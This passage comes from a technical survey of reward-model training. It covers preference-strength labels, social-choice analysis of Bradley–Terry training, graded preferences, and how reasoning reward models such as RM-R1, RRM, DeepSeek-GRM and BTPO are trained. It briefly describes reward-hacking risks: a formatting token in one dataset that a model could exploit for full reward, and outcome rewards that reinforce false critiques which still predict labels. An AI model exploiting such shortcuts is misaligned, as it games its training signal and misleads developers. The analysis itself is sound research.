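They prove that this method finds the developer's preferred model if the amounts are accurate and cover every prompt and pair of answers. In their experiments, they apply the same loss to DPO and call the result CDPO.

In the first experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could also judge the models as a whole. With so few prompts, DPO simply favours the model that wins more of them, while CDPO favours the model with the larger total amount. Across 401 cases, CDPO selected the better model 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where CDPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. (These add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right when the annotator had no preference.)

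This is the most direct evidence that knowing preference strength helps, but it probably overstates the benefit. The same group of annotators supplied both the amounts and the overall judgements, so they may have compared the models by adding up the amounts. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising.

Their second experiment used simulated preferences. A reward model scored pairs of answers, and the researchers trained one policy on the score gaps and another only on which answer scored higher. The same reward model then scored both policies' answers. The policy trained on gaps had a 50% higher average score, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the other did after 14,000. This shows how useful perfectly accurate preference strengths would be, but people's own reports of how strongly they prefer an answer are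 much noisier.

The third experiment trained policies on the real CardinalPrefs data:

| Measure | DPO (binary labels) | CDPO (amounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Accuracy weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Accuracy weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Accuracy on pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
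| Accuracy on pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard wins against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on important pairs and worse on style, as the theory predicts. But both methods were barely better than guessing on the unweighted measure. The Arena-Hard gain is 55% in relative terms but only 2.1 percentage points, or about ten more wins in 500 comparisons.

The results also depended heavily on $\beta$, a setting that limits how far training moves the policy from its starting point. The table uses a $\beta$ of 0.1. At 0.01, unweighted accuracy was 65.0% for CDPO and 50.0% for DPO, while at 0.25 it was 34.0% for both. CDPO did at least as well as DPO on the first three measures at all of these settings, but its advantage ranged from 0 to 28 points.

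Whitfill and Slocum also tested whether Bradley–Terry training recovers the stated amounts. On held-out pairs, CDPO's squared error in predicting them was 56% lower than DPO's. Part of this advantage is expected, because CDPO is trained to minimise that error and DPO isn't. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the Bradley–Terry model must be wrong because the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. This is weaker evidence, because the model's logistic assumption applies only to noise within a comparison, and the true gaps across pairs can have any distribution.

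### Why unlimited noiseless labels are not enough

Zhao and colleagues use voting theory to calculate how much value a training method can lose when it has only binary labels. They treat a pretrained language model as a fixed set of strategies, such as answering directly or checking each step. Further training changes only which strategy the model uses for which prompt. The model can't tell all prompts apart, so some must share a strategy. In voting terms, each prompt is a voter, each strategy is a candidate, and prompts that share a strategy are like voters in a district who share a representative.

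The table adapts their example, with invented values for three prompts that the model cannot distinguish.

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Specialised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The careful strategy has the highest total but isn't the best on any single prompt. The Borda count, a voting rule, gives a candidate two points for each first place and one for each second place. The direct strategy gets four points, the careful one three and the specialised one two, so the direct strategy wins. Another rule could choose the careful strategy from the same rankings. But if that strategy were worth only 0.1 on each prompt, the rankings wouldn't change and the direct strategy would be best, so that rule would choose wrongly.

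Zhao and colleagues prove that every training method has this weakness, even with unlimited noiseless labels on any answers it requests. For any pretrained model with $n$ strategies, there are values for which the best reachable model is better than the one the method selects by a factor, called distortion, of at least order $\sqrt{n}$. The result assumes far more prompts than strategies or distinctions the model can make between prompts. The proof doesn't establish how common such cases are.

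Reasoning may be one such case. Models that solve hard problems often backtrack, stopping to question and redo earlier steps. Backtracking makes answers to easy questions longer for no benefit but can fix mistakes in answers to hard ones. Zhao and colleagues selected 50 questions and, for each, two correct answers from a language model, only one of which backtracked. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases. Because both answers were correct, the test left out the cases where backtracking helps most, but it shows how labels on individual answers can count against a strategy that is better overall.

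A little information about preference strength removes most of the worst-case loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps distortion below a constant, however many strategies there are. The number of questions about strength it needs is proportional to only $\log^2 n$. In practice, annotators could flag especially bad answers or say how strong a few of their preferences are.

### How training combines people who disagree

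Both arguments so far apply even if only one person's preferences matter. Most datasets combine labels from many people, so reward model training also has to resolve their disagreements. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Bradley–Terry training does this with the Borda rule. The result applies to a single prompt with unlimited labels and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

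An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random rival. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual one:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(R(y)-R(y'))\big]$$

The right-hand side rises whenever $R(y)$ rises, so the answer with the highest Borda score always gets the highest reward.

Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 people rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and everyone prefers B to C. A's average win rate is 60%, B's is 70% and C's is 20%. The Bradley–Terry scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, even though 60% of people prefer A.

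B wins because it is nobody's last choice. If developers removed C from the dataset, A would win. A would also win if they took a majority vote on each pair before training, as many do, because it would beat both B and C.

Whether B deserves to win depends on how much people care, as two invented sets of values show:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: value to each of the 60 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
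| Case 1: value to each of the 40 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Case 1: average** | **0.60** | **0.94** | **0.20** |
| Case 2: value to each of the 60 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Case 2: value to each of the 40 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Case 2: average** | **0.92** | **0.46** | **0.36** |

The rankings are identical, but B is the best answer on average in the first case and A is in the second.

Noise in people's choices gives some information about how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Halpern and colleagues describe bounds for annotators whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with values between 0 and 1 and a parameter $\eta$ that measures how sharply choices respond to differences in value. When $\eta$ is large, the Borda winner's average value to people can be worse than the best possible by a factor of at least about $\eta$. No method that collects one comparison from each person can guarantee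 a factor better than about $\eta/2$. The bounds grow with $\eta$ because people who almost always choose the answer they value more reveal little about how much more they value it.

Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy to maximise its win rate against the strongest opposing policy, usually by having the policy compete against versions of itself. It achieves the $\eta/2$ guarantee by not reducing preferences to a single score. In the example, the policy would always give answer A, which beats each rival by 60 to 40. If majorities instead preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy would mix the three answers.

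Nash learning still can't distinguish the two cases in the table, so it chooses A in both. In the first case, this gives an average value of 0.60 instead of 0.94; in the second, A is the right choice. Nash learning improves the worst-case guarantee but doesn't recover how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues also describe work that, under certain assumptions, recovers the mix of preferences in the population from two comparisons per person, provided both are linked to that person. Developers could then choose answers by average value or favour those that leave nobody badly off.

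### Ratings and graded preferences on the same answers

An experiment on richer labels should use the same prompts and answers for each type of label, since otherwise better answers could explain the result. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) made such a comparison before most of this theory appeared. As in HelpSteer3, annotators rated both answers to each prompt, then graded their preference from "slightly better" to "much better". After filtering, 6,766 pairs remained for training.

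The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter reward models with several losses. A regular Bradley–Terry loss used only the direction of each preference. Two variants also used its strength $m$, which was 1, 2 or 3. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores, the variants are

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta-m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The margin loss encourages a larger gap between the two responses' rewards when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss has the same effect as showing the reward model a "much better" pair three times. Another model learned to predict the helpfulness ratings directly. The table gives the models' scores on the original RewardBench, which has 2,985 preference pairs.

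| Training signal | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Direction only | 91.5 |
| Direction and strength, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Direction and strength, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then scaled loss | 93.7 |

Using preference strength therefore added 1.2 points with the scaled loss and nothing with the other loss. The gain was also uneven, as scores rose on safety and difficult chat comparisons but fell on reasoning.

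Ratings and comparisons partly complement each other. Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs whose answers had equal helpfulness ratings. This may explain why training on both kinds of data worked best.

The benefit was harder to see in policies. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained three policies with DPO, using the regular, margin and scaled losses. The policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, each with an uncertainty of almost three points. Wang and colleagues still used the scaled loss for the scalar models they later trained on HelpSteer3, citing the reward-model results.

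Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that these losses contain arbitrary numbers. Nothing about how people grade answers implies that "much better" should count three times as much as "slightly better". They instead learn thresholds that divide score gaps into grades, and give each grade the probability

$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(\zeta_{\text{upper}}-\Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{lower}}-\Delta)$$

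where $\zeta_{\text{lower}}$ and $\zeta_{\text{upper}}$ are the thresholds on either side of the grade. If "better" covers gaps from 2 to 4, for example, a pair with a gap of 2.5 has a 44% chance of that grade and an 18% chance of "much better". The method matched or beat the older losses on several benchmarks, and predicted held-out grades to within one level about 85% of the time. That is a lenient standard. On a scale with three grades in each direction, always answering "better" for the preferred answer would never be more than one level off.

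Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, found less benefit from preference strength that annotators state themselves. Their method uses only the order of strengths, sorting each annotator's comparisons from strongest to weakest and training the reward model to give stronger preferences larger reward gaps. They tested it on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses and labeled their preference slight or clear. Over 30 training runs, stated strength raised the average RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points over ordinary Bradley–Terry training, but the difference was not statistically significant.

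Agreement among the four annotators was a better measure of strength. Using it raised the score by 3.0 points and matched the ordinary method's final result with about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair needed four judgements, so this doesn't reduce the total amount of annotation. The results suggest that repeated judgements can be more informative about strength than annotators' own descriptions of it.

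Response times, which Xing recommends collecting, did not help in this dataset. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the annotators' other tasks, such as writing justifications, obscured the time spent choosing.

### The case against asking for strength

Different people may use the same number for different strengths of preference. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, note that even annotators who agree on the better answer can give inconsistent scores. Learned thresholds don't solve this if they are the same for every annotator. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. This corrects for people who always name large sums, but it also removes real differences in how much people care.

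Strength judgements are also noisy. The agreement statistic for the graded preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference was 0.489 before filtering and rose to 0.878 only after the same kind of filtering as in HelpSteer3. CardinalPrefs annotators agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared set, and only one person gave an amount for each training pair.

Measuring preference strength in money has its own problems. The CardinalPrefs annotators never paid the amounts they stated, although Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which real and hypothetical payments were fairly similar. Their proof also assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a person. The economics paper *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) warns that when that assumption is false, comparisons based on small amounts are the most likely to be reversed.

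The same paper analyses a setting where the payment a person would accept to switch options measures how well they understand the choice. An annotator who misses a medical error will offer little to have it corrected, so asking annotators for payment amounts doesn't fix errors missed in binary labels.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) argues that people find it easier to call a preference strong or weak than to give it a number, and many datasets already record this distinction. Chittepu and colleagues avoid scales by asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger, for example whether correcting the medical advice matters more than fixing the typo. This provides the comparison across prompts that ordinary labels lack. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result that, under reasonable assumptions, enough comparisons of this kind determine all the values up to a common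 scale and offset.

In their main tests, Chittepu and colleagues simulated these judgements from language models' ratings in UltraFeedback. One version of the method compared every preference with the same number of weaker ones. It was about 8 points more accurate than the best alternative, but the gain came from weak preferences, and accuracy on strong ones fell. Another version paired preferences at random, so strong ones appeared more often as the stronger of the two. It was less accurate but produced policies whose answers won more comparisons. Because pairwise accuracy ignores preference strength, choosing a method by accuracy alone would have led to the worse policy.

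## How a reasoning reward model is trained on binary labels

Reasoning reward models can learn from the same binary labels as scalar ones, but they need a different training method. A scalar reward model outputs numbers, which the Bradley–Terry loss can adjust directly. A reasoning reward model outputs a critique and a verdict, and the label specifies only the verdict. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning, in which the reward model writes several critiques of the same preference pair and training makes the ones whose verdict matches the label more likely. Many developers first train the model to imitate critiques written by a stronger model, which adds information that the labels don't contain.

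### From a preference pair to a reward

Each training step has four parts:

1. A program puts the prompt and both answers into one input, with instructions to compare the answers and finish with a verdict in a fixed format.
2. The reward model samples several outputs for this input. Each one, called a rollout, has its own critique and verdict.
3. A program extracts each verdict and checks whether it matches the label.
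4. The training algorithm makes rollouts with the right verdict more likely and the others less likely.

For the Euro 2024 pair, one rollout might prefer the Spain answer because it names the right winner, and another might prefer the England answer because it has the right date and city. The label favours the Spain answer, so the first rollout earns a reward of 1 and the second a reward of -1. For a rollout $i$ with verdict $v_i$ and a pair with label $l$, this outcome reward is

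$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v_i = l \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The usual algorithm for the last step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the others for the same pair. It gives every rollout an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training raises or lowers the rollout's probability:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average reward of the $G$ rollouts in the group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their rewards. Suppose six of eight verdicts are right. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the advantage is +0.58 for each right rollout and -1.73 for each wrong one. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in offset and scale.

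| Right verdicts out of 8 | Advantage of each right rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | -0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | -0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | -1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | -1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | -2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

As the last row shows, if all eight verdicts are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The reward model then learns nothing from the label, even though the pair took as much computation as any other.

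Unanimous groups become common as the reward model improves. If each verdict has an independent 90% chance of being right, a group of four rollouts is unanimous 66% of the time, a group of seven 48% and a group of 16 19%. Larger groups waste fewer labels but take more compute to generate. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce a reasoning reward model called DeepSeek-GRM. They reduce the waste by having a smaller model judge each pair three times in advance and dropping the pairs it always gets right.

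A group in which every critique disagrees with the label can be useful, because sometimes the label is wrong. If all eight critiques correctly favour the answer that the annotator rejected, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of zero. But if one critique agrees with the mistaken label, it gets an advantage of +2.65, and the seven correct ones get -0.38 each.

### Every token gets the same credit

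A critique may contain hundreds of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time, but the outcome reward is a single number for the whole rollout. GRPO applies the rollout's advantage to every token in it. The full objective is

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \bar{\rho}_{i,t}A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares the token's probability under the current model with its probability when the rollout was sampled, and $\bar{\rho}_{i,t}$ is the same ratio clipped to a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio beyond that range. The last term penalises the model for drifting away from its starting point.

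Nothing inside the brackets depends on whether a particular sentence is true. If a critique wrongly states that Spain won in Munich but correctly chooses the Spain answer, training makes both the false sentence and the correct verdict more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a credit assignment problem, in which one final reward has to supervise many tokens.

Using many rollouts can partly solve the problem. Suppose a sentence appears in three of the six right rollouts and one of the two wrong ones. Its advantages add up to $3 \times 0.58 - 1.73$, or about zero. A sentence that appears only in right rollouts has a positive total, so training favours statements that predict the label. But a false statement can predict the label as well as a true one, so the outcome reward can reinforce unsound critiques.

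Liu and colleagues tried four values of $\beta$, which sets the strength of the penalty for drifting, and found the largest, 0.08, the most stable. When the value was too small, the reward model tended to collapse on a few parts of the benchmarks, such as the chat questions in RewardBench, and showed biases in other areas.

### What a first stage on critiques adds

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce critiques that the model already sometimes writes. Developers therefore often begin with supervised learning, training the model to reproduce critiques from another source. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents a family of reasoning reward models, does this with about 8,700 preference pairs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the pairs and got about 25% wrong. For the pairs it got wrong, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the failed critique and the correct label and asked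 for a corrected critique.

The training loss for a critique and verdict with tokens $c_1, \dots, c_T$ is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(c_t \mid x, y_a, y_b, c_1,\dots,c_{t-1})$$

where $\pi$ is the reward model's probability for the next token, given the prompt $x$, the answers $y_a$ and $y_b$, and the text so far. A binary label carries at most one bit, whereas this loss provides a target for every token. It teaches the model which facts Claude or o3 checked, which criteria they used and how they weighed them. None of this is in the labels, so a reward model that goes through this stage has not learned from binary labels alone.

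Chen and colleagues measured how much each part of their method added, using a 32-billion-parameter model and the original RewardBench.

| Training and prompt | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on labels | 89.5 |
| The same, with a prompt that asks for a rubric | 90.1 |
| The same, with separate instructions for chat and reasoning tasks | 90.8 |
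| The same, after a first stage on critiques | 91.4 |

Labels and a better prompt therefore produced most of the improvement on this benchmark, and the critiques added 0.6 points. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, partly because training was less stable without the first stage. In a 14-billion-parameter model trained only with reinforcement learning, critiques grew longer and the reward dropped sharply near the end of training. When the first stage was included, the reward rose smoothly.

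They also give an example in which the two methods lead to different criteria for judging answers to a prompt about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The model without the first stage wrote a rubric based on relevance, range and clarity, and preferred a long list that included symptoms not typical of the disease. The model with the first stage gave accuracy 40% of the weight, identified the doubtful symptoms and preferred the other answer. The researchers selected this one case, so it illustrates the possible benefit but doesn't show how common it is.

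Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison for DeepSeek-GRM, averaging scores over several benchmarks. A model trained only on general instructions scored 66.1. Adding a first stage of training on critiques raised this to 68.8, adding reinforcement learning instead raised it to 68.7, and adding both raised it to 69.9. The two stages helped about equally on their own, but together they added less than the sum of their separate gains.

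The critiques for DeepSeek-GRM came from another language model, DeepSeek-V2.5. It judged each pair three times, and the researchers kept only critiques that led to the right judgement. They also dropped pairs that it judged correctly every time. Because it failed repeatedly on some pairs, they added another attempt with a hint in the prompt showing which answer was better. For pairs from HelpSteer2, the hint also included how strongly the annotators preferred that answer. Critiques written with hints sometimes skipped the analysis, especially on reasoning tasks. Removing them lowered the first-stage score less than removing the critiques written without hints.

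The models in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), called RRMs, are trained without such a stage and need no examples of critiques. But they start from models that DeepSeek had already trained on the outputs of its larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. According to Chen and colleagues, that training used 800,000 examples. RRMs therefore also benefit from another model's written reasoning. *ConsistRM* (2026) describes dependence on high-quality labels or reasoning traces as a common limitation of reasoning reward models.

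### Three training recipes compared

RM-R1, RRM and DeepSeek-GRM all use GRPO with rewards of 1 and -1, but they differ in most other respects.

| | RM-R1 | RRM | DeepSeek-GRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for reinforcement learning | About 64,000 pairs | About 420,000 pairs | 237,000 examples with one, two or more answers |
| First stage | About 8,700 critiques from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 | None, but the starting model had learned from DeepSeek-R1 | 186,000 examples with critiques from DeepSeek-V2.5, plus 1.07 million general instruction examples |
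| Judgement | Choice of one answer | Choice of one answer | Score from 1 to 10 for each answer |
| Condition for a reward of 1 | The choice matches the label | The choice matches the label | The best answer gets the highest score, with no tie |
| Criteria | Model writes a rubric or solves the problem itself | Fixed list in the prompt | Model writes its own principles |
| Rollouts per group | 7 | 16 | 4 |

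Some of the labels come from a model or a program rather than from people. For RRM, GPT-4o labelled about 80,000 pairs. Another 180,000 pairs came from questions with known answers, where a program paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. The label on such a pair records which answer is correct, which may not be the one a person would prefer. The 32-billion-parameter RRM used all of these sources, but drew five-eighths of its training examples from Skywork-Reward, an existing preference dataset.

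Chen and colleagues found that in the pairs from one source, which made up about 30% of that dataset, every rejected answer contained a particular formatting token and no preferred answer did. A reward model could have earned the full outcome reward on these pairs by detecting the token, whatever critique it wrote, so the researchers removed the pairs.

RM-R1 prompts the model to classify each task as chat or reasoning before judging the answers. For chat, which includes safety questions, the model writes a rubric with weights, justifies it and compares the two answers against it. For reasoning tasks, such as mathematics and code, the model solves the problem itself and then looks for errors in the answers. The reward depends only on the final choice, so a good rubric increases the reward only if it makes the correct verdict more likely.

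RRM instead gives the model a general list of criteria, such as accuracy, helpfulness and following instructions, and uses reinforcement learning to shape the analysis. The outcome reward changed how the model wrote, although the evidence is a keyword count, which doesn't measure whether the model's checking was sound. Words that signal a change of perspective appeared in 41% of the 32-billion-parameter RRM's outputs, up from 34% for the starting model. The share of outputs with words that signal a check of earlier steps rose from 53% to 63%, while the share with words that signal breaking a problem into parts fell from 17% to 8%.

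DeepSeek-GRM writes principles for each prompt, then a critique and a score for every answer. Liu and colleagues call this pointwise, though the model can read all the answers together instead of judging each one separately. This format can handle any number of answers. It also allows tied scores, but training treats a tie for first place as a failure. Scores of 8 and 7 earn the same reward as scores of 10 and 1, so the outcome reward doesn't teach the model how large the gap should be.

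Good principles can improve accuracy, but they are hard to write. In a preliminary test on difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with principles it wrote itself. Keeping only the principles that had led to judgements matching the labels raised the score to 77.8%. This filter used the test's correct answers, so the result shows the potential value of good principles rather than what a model can achieve unaided. In the trained DeepSeek-GRM, removing principles lowered the average score from 69.9 to 67.5.

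### Extra computation when judging

A reasoning reward model can often improve its judgements by writing more. Chen and colleagues trained and tested versions of RM-R1 with token limits from 512 to 8,192 and found that average accuracy rose with the limit. A model can also sample several critiques of the same pair and take a majority vote. With 16 votes, the 32-billion-parameter RRM's score on the original RewardBench rose from 91.2 to 91.9, and the 7-billion-parameter version's rose from 82.2 to 84.8.

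DeepSeek-GRM adds up the scores from several samples. One sample scores an answer from 1 to 10, while 32 samples give a total from 32 to 320, which allows finer distinctions. The average benchmark score was 67.9 with one sample and 71.0 with 32. Liu and colleagues also used the labels to train a scalar model to predict which critiques had led to correct judgements. Counting only the half of the samples that this model rated highest raised the benchmark average to 72.8.

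RRM compares two answers at a time, so choosing the best of many takes several comparisons. It can hold a knockout tournament, which needs $n-1$ comparisons for $n$ answers, or compare every pair and calculate Elo ratings, as in chess. For eight answers, the knockout takes seven comparisons and the Elo method takes 28. The extra comparisons added little accuracy on mathematics problems, where the 32-billion-parameter RRM chose a correct answer 90.0% of the time with the knockout and 90.3% with Elo ratings.

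The extra computation matters most when the reward model trains a policy. In one experiment, RRM judged groups of eight answers by comparing each answer with four random opponents. Each group required 32 comparisons, each with a written analysis, while a scalar reward model would have needed eight scores. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) proposes a single model that can switch between quick scoring and longer reasoning.

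### The earlier approach: preference optimization on critiques

Before GRPO became common for this purpose, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, trained a reasoning reward model with DPO, the method that trains a policy directly on preference pairs. Here, the preferred and rejected texts were the reward model's own critiques. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged pairs from UltraFeedback, and the researchers matched critiques that led to the right verdict with critiques that led to the wrong one. If $c_w$ and $v_w$ are a critique and verdict that match the label, and $c_l$ and $v_l$ are ones that don't, the loss is

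$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(c_w,v_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c_w,v_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(c_l,v_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c_l,v_l)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and all probabilities depend on the prompt and the two answers. The loss falls when the right critique becomes more likely relative to the wrong one.

The model improved only when it also learned from critiques that led to wrong verdicts. When Mahan and colleagues used supervised training on only the critiques that led to right verdicts, the model reached 67.4% accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, about the same as the untrained model's 67.8%. DPO, which trains on both kinds of critique, reached 73.9%, similar to a Bradley–Terry model. A plausible reason is that imitation mostly repeats what the model already does, and some of the right verdicts are lucky guesses. Comparing the two kinds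 of critique shows the model what distinguishes them.

The source of the critiques also mattered. The researchers trained one model on critiques written by another model that already knew the right answer. The trained model matched DPO on UltraFeedback but did worse than the untrained model on the original RewardBench. The researchers suggest that such critiques differ too much from what the trained model would write itself when it faces new tasks.

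DPO and GRPO therefore use labels in much the same way, and neither learns from a pair on which every verdict is right. The main difference is that GRPO keeps generating new critiques as the model changes, so it can correct mistakes that appear during training. DPO in this form learns from a stored set of critiques that researchers refresh only between rounds.

### Treating the critique as a hidden variable

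Rewarding a verdict for matching the label treats a preference like the answer to a mathematics problem, either right or wrong. In *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this discards the statistical model that makes training scalar reward models reliable. Their method, BTPO, incorporates critiques into the Bradley–Terry model.

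The reward model reads one answer at a time. It writes a critique $o$, then faces a question such as whether the answer is good. The probability that it would reply "Yes" is the score for that critique. Because the dataset doesn't record what reasoning led to the preference, BTPO treats the critique as a hidden variable and averages over all the critiques the model might write:

$$p(y) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[\pi(\text{Yes} \mid y, o)\big], \qquad P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \frac{p_c}{p_c+p_r}$$

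Here $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the averages for the chosen and rejected answers. They replace the strengths in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

The loss is $L = -\log\frac{p_c}{p_c+p_r} = \log(p_c+p_r) - \log p_c$. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, its gradient is

$$\nabla L = \frac{p_c\nabla\log p_c + p_r\nabla\log p_r}{p_c+p_r} - \nabla\log p_c = -\frac{p_r}{p_c+p_r}\big(\nabla\log p_c - \nabla\log p_r\big)$$

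The fraction in front is the probability that the reward model gives to the opposite label, just as in scalar training.

The remaining difficulty is that $p$ is an average over critiques, so its gradient has to cover both the score and the choice of critique. BTPO samples $n$ critiques for each answer and estimates

$$\nabla\log p \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big(\nabla\log\pi(\text{Yes}\mid y,o_i) + \nabla\log\pi(o_i\mid y)\big), \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(\text{Yes}\mid y,o_i)}{\sum_j \pi(\text{Yes}\mid y,o_j)}$$

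The first term inside the brackets changes the score that follows a given critique, and the second changes how likely the model is to write that critique.

For example, suppose four critiques of the chosen answer lead to "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and four critiques of the rejected answer lead to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are 0.5 and 0.25, so the model gives the label a probability of 67% and the factor in front is 0.33. The most favourable critique of the chosen answer has a weight of 0.45 and the least favourable has 0.05, so training raises the probability of the most favourable one much more. For the rejected answer, training lowers the probability of the most favourable critique the most.

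### How this differs from rewarding a match

An outcome reward is the same whether the model ranks a pair correctly by a narrow or a wide margin, while BTPO uses the probabilities themselves. With BTPO, the model can therefore learn from a pair even if it already ranks the answers correctly every time, because some critiques still lead to higher scores than others.

The two methods also weight pairs differently. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, so its weights vary across pairs, although Feng and colleagues describe earlier methods as weighting every pair equally. Let $q$ be the probability that the model's verdict matches the label, and let $z$ be the corresponding log-odds. With large groups, and ignoring clipping and differences in length, GRPO's update is proportional to $\sqrt{q(1-q)}\,\nabla z$. The Bradley–Terry gradient is proportional to $(1-q)\,\nabla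 z$.

| Probability of matching the label | GRPO weight | Bradley–Terry weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

GRPO puts the most weight on pairs where the model is undecided, while a Bradley–Terry loss puts the most weight on pairs the model gets wrong. Emphasizing the latter helps if those pairs are difficult but correctly labeled, and hurts if their labels are mistaken.

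Feng and colleagues compared the methods on three sets of preference pairs, covering helpfulness and harmlessness, instruction following, and mathematics. Each set had 14,000 to 20,000 training pairs. The table shows the accuracy of reward models built from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. For models that compare two answers, accuracy is averaged over both answer orders.

| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
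|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 as released | 62.7% | 52.2% | 55.0% |
| RM-R1 with further training on each dataset | 62.7% | 52.2% | 55.9% |
| GRPO, comparing two answers | 64.7% | 52.2% | 53.7% |
| BTPO | 70.4% | 61.4% | 85.4% |

GRPO's results on the last two datasets are close to chance, so the comparison may exaggerate BTPO's advantage. The GRPO model was not first trained on critiques, and Feng and colleagues note that formatting errors can lower accuracy. RM-R1 was first trained on critiques and did no better, but it learned from different data. Unlike this version of GRPO, BTPO also judges one answer at a time and uses a probability instead of a written verdict.

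A scalar Bradley–Terry model is a stronger baseline. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 69.2%, 58.7% and 77.2% on the three datasets, against 70.5%, 61.4% and 81.6% for BTPO. The gain was largest in mathematics, where working through an answer is most likely to reveal an error. Giving the scalar model critiques written by the untrained Llama model changed its scores by at most one point, which suggests that BTPO improved the critiques rather than only adding text.

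Removing the factor $p_r/(p_c+p_r)$ lowered BTPO's scores to 59.1%, 58.5% and 62.1%. Feng and colleagues connect this drop to the poor results of earlier methods. But without the factor, training keeps pushing the two responses' scores apart even when the model is already right. GRPO with an outcome reward doesn't do this, so the test doesn't establish why GRPO did badly.

### When the order of the answers changes the verdict

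A reward model that reads two answers together can strongly favour one position. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) measured this by testing models on the same pairs in their original order and with every pair reversed. On instruction-following comparisons, the 7-billion-parameter RRM scored 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other, so at least 46% of its judgements must have changed from right to wrong. Its average of 52.7% was barely better than guessing. A 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored 81.8% and 69.9% in the two orders on another instruction-following test.

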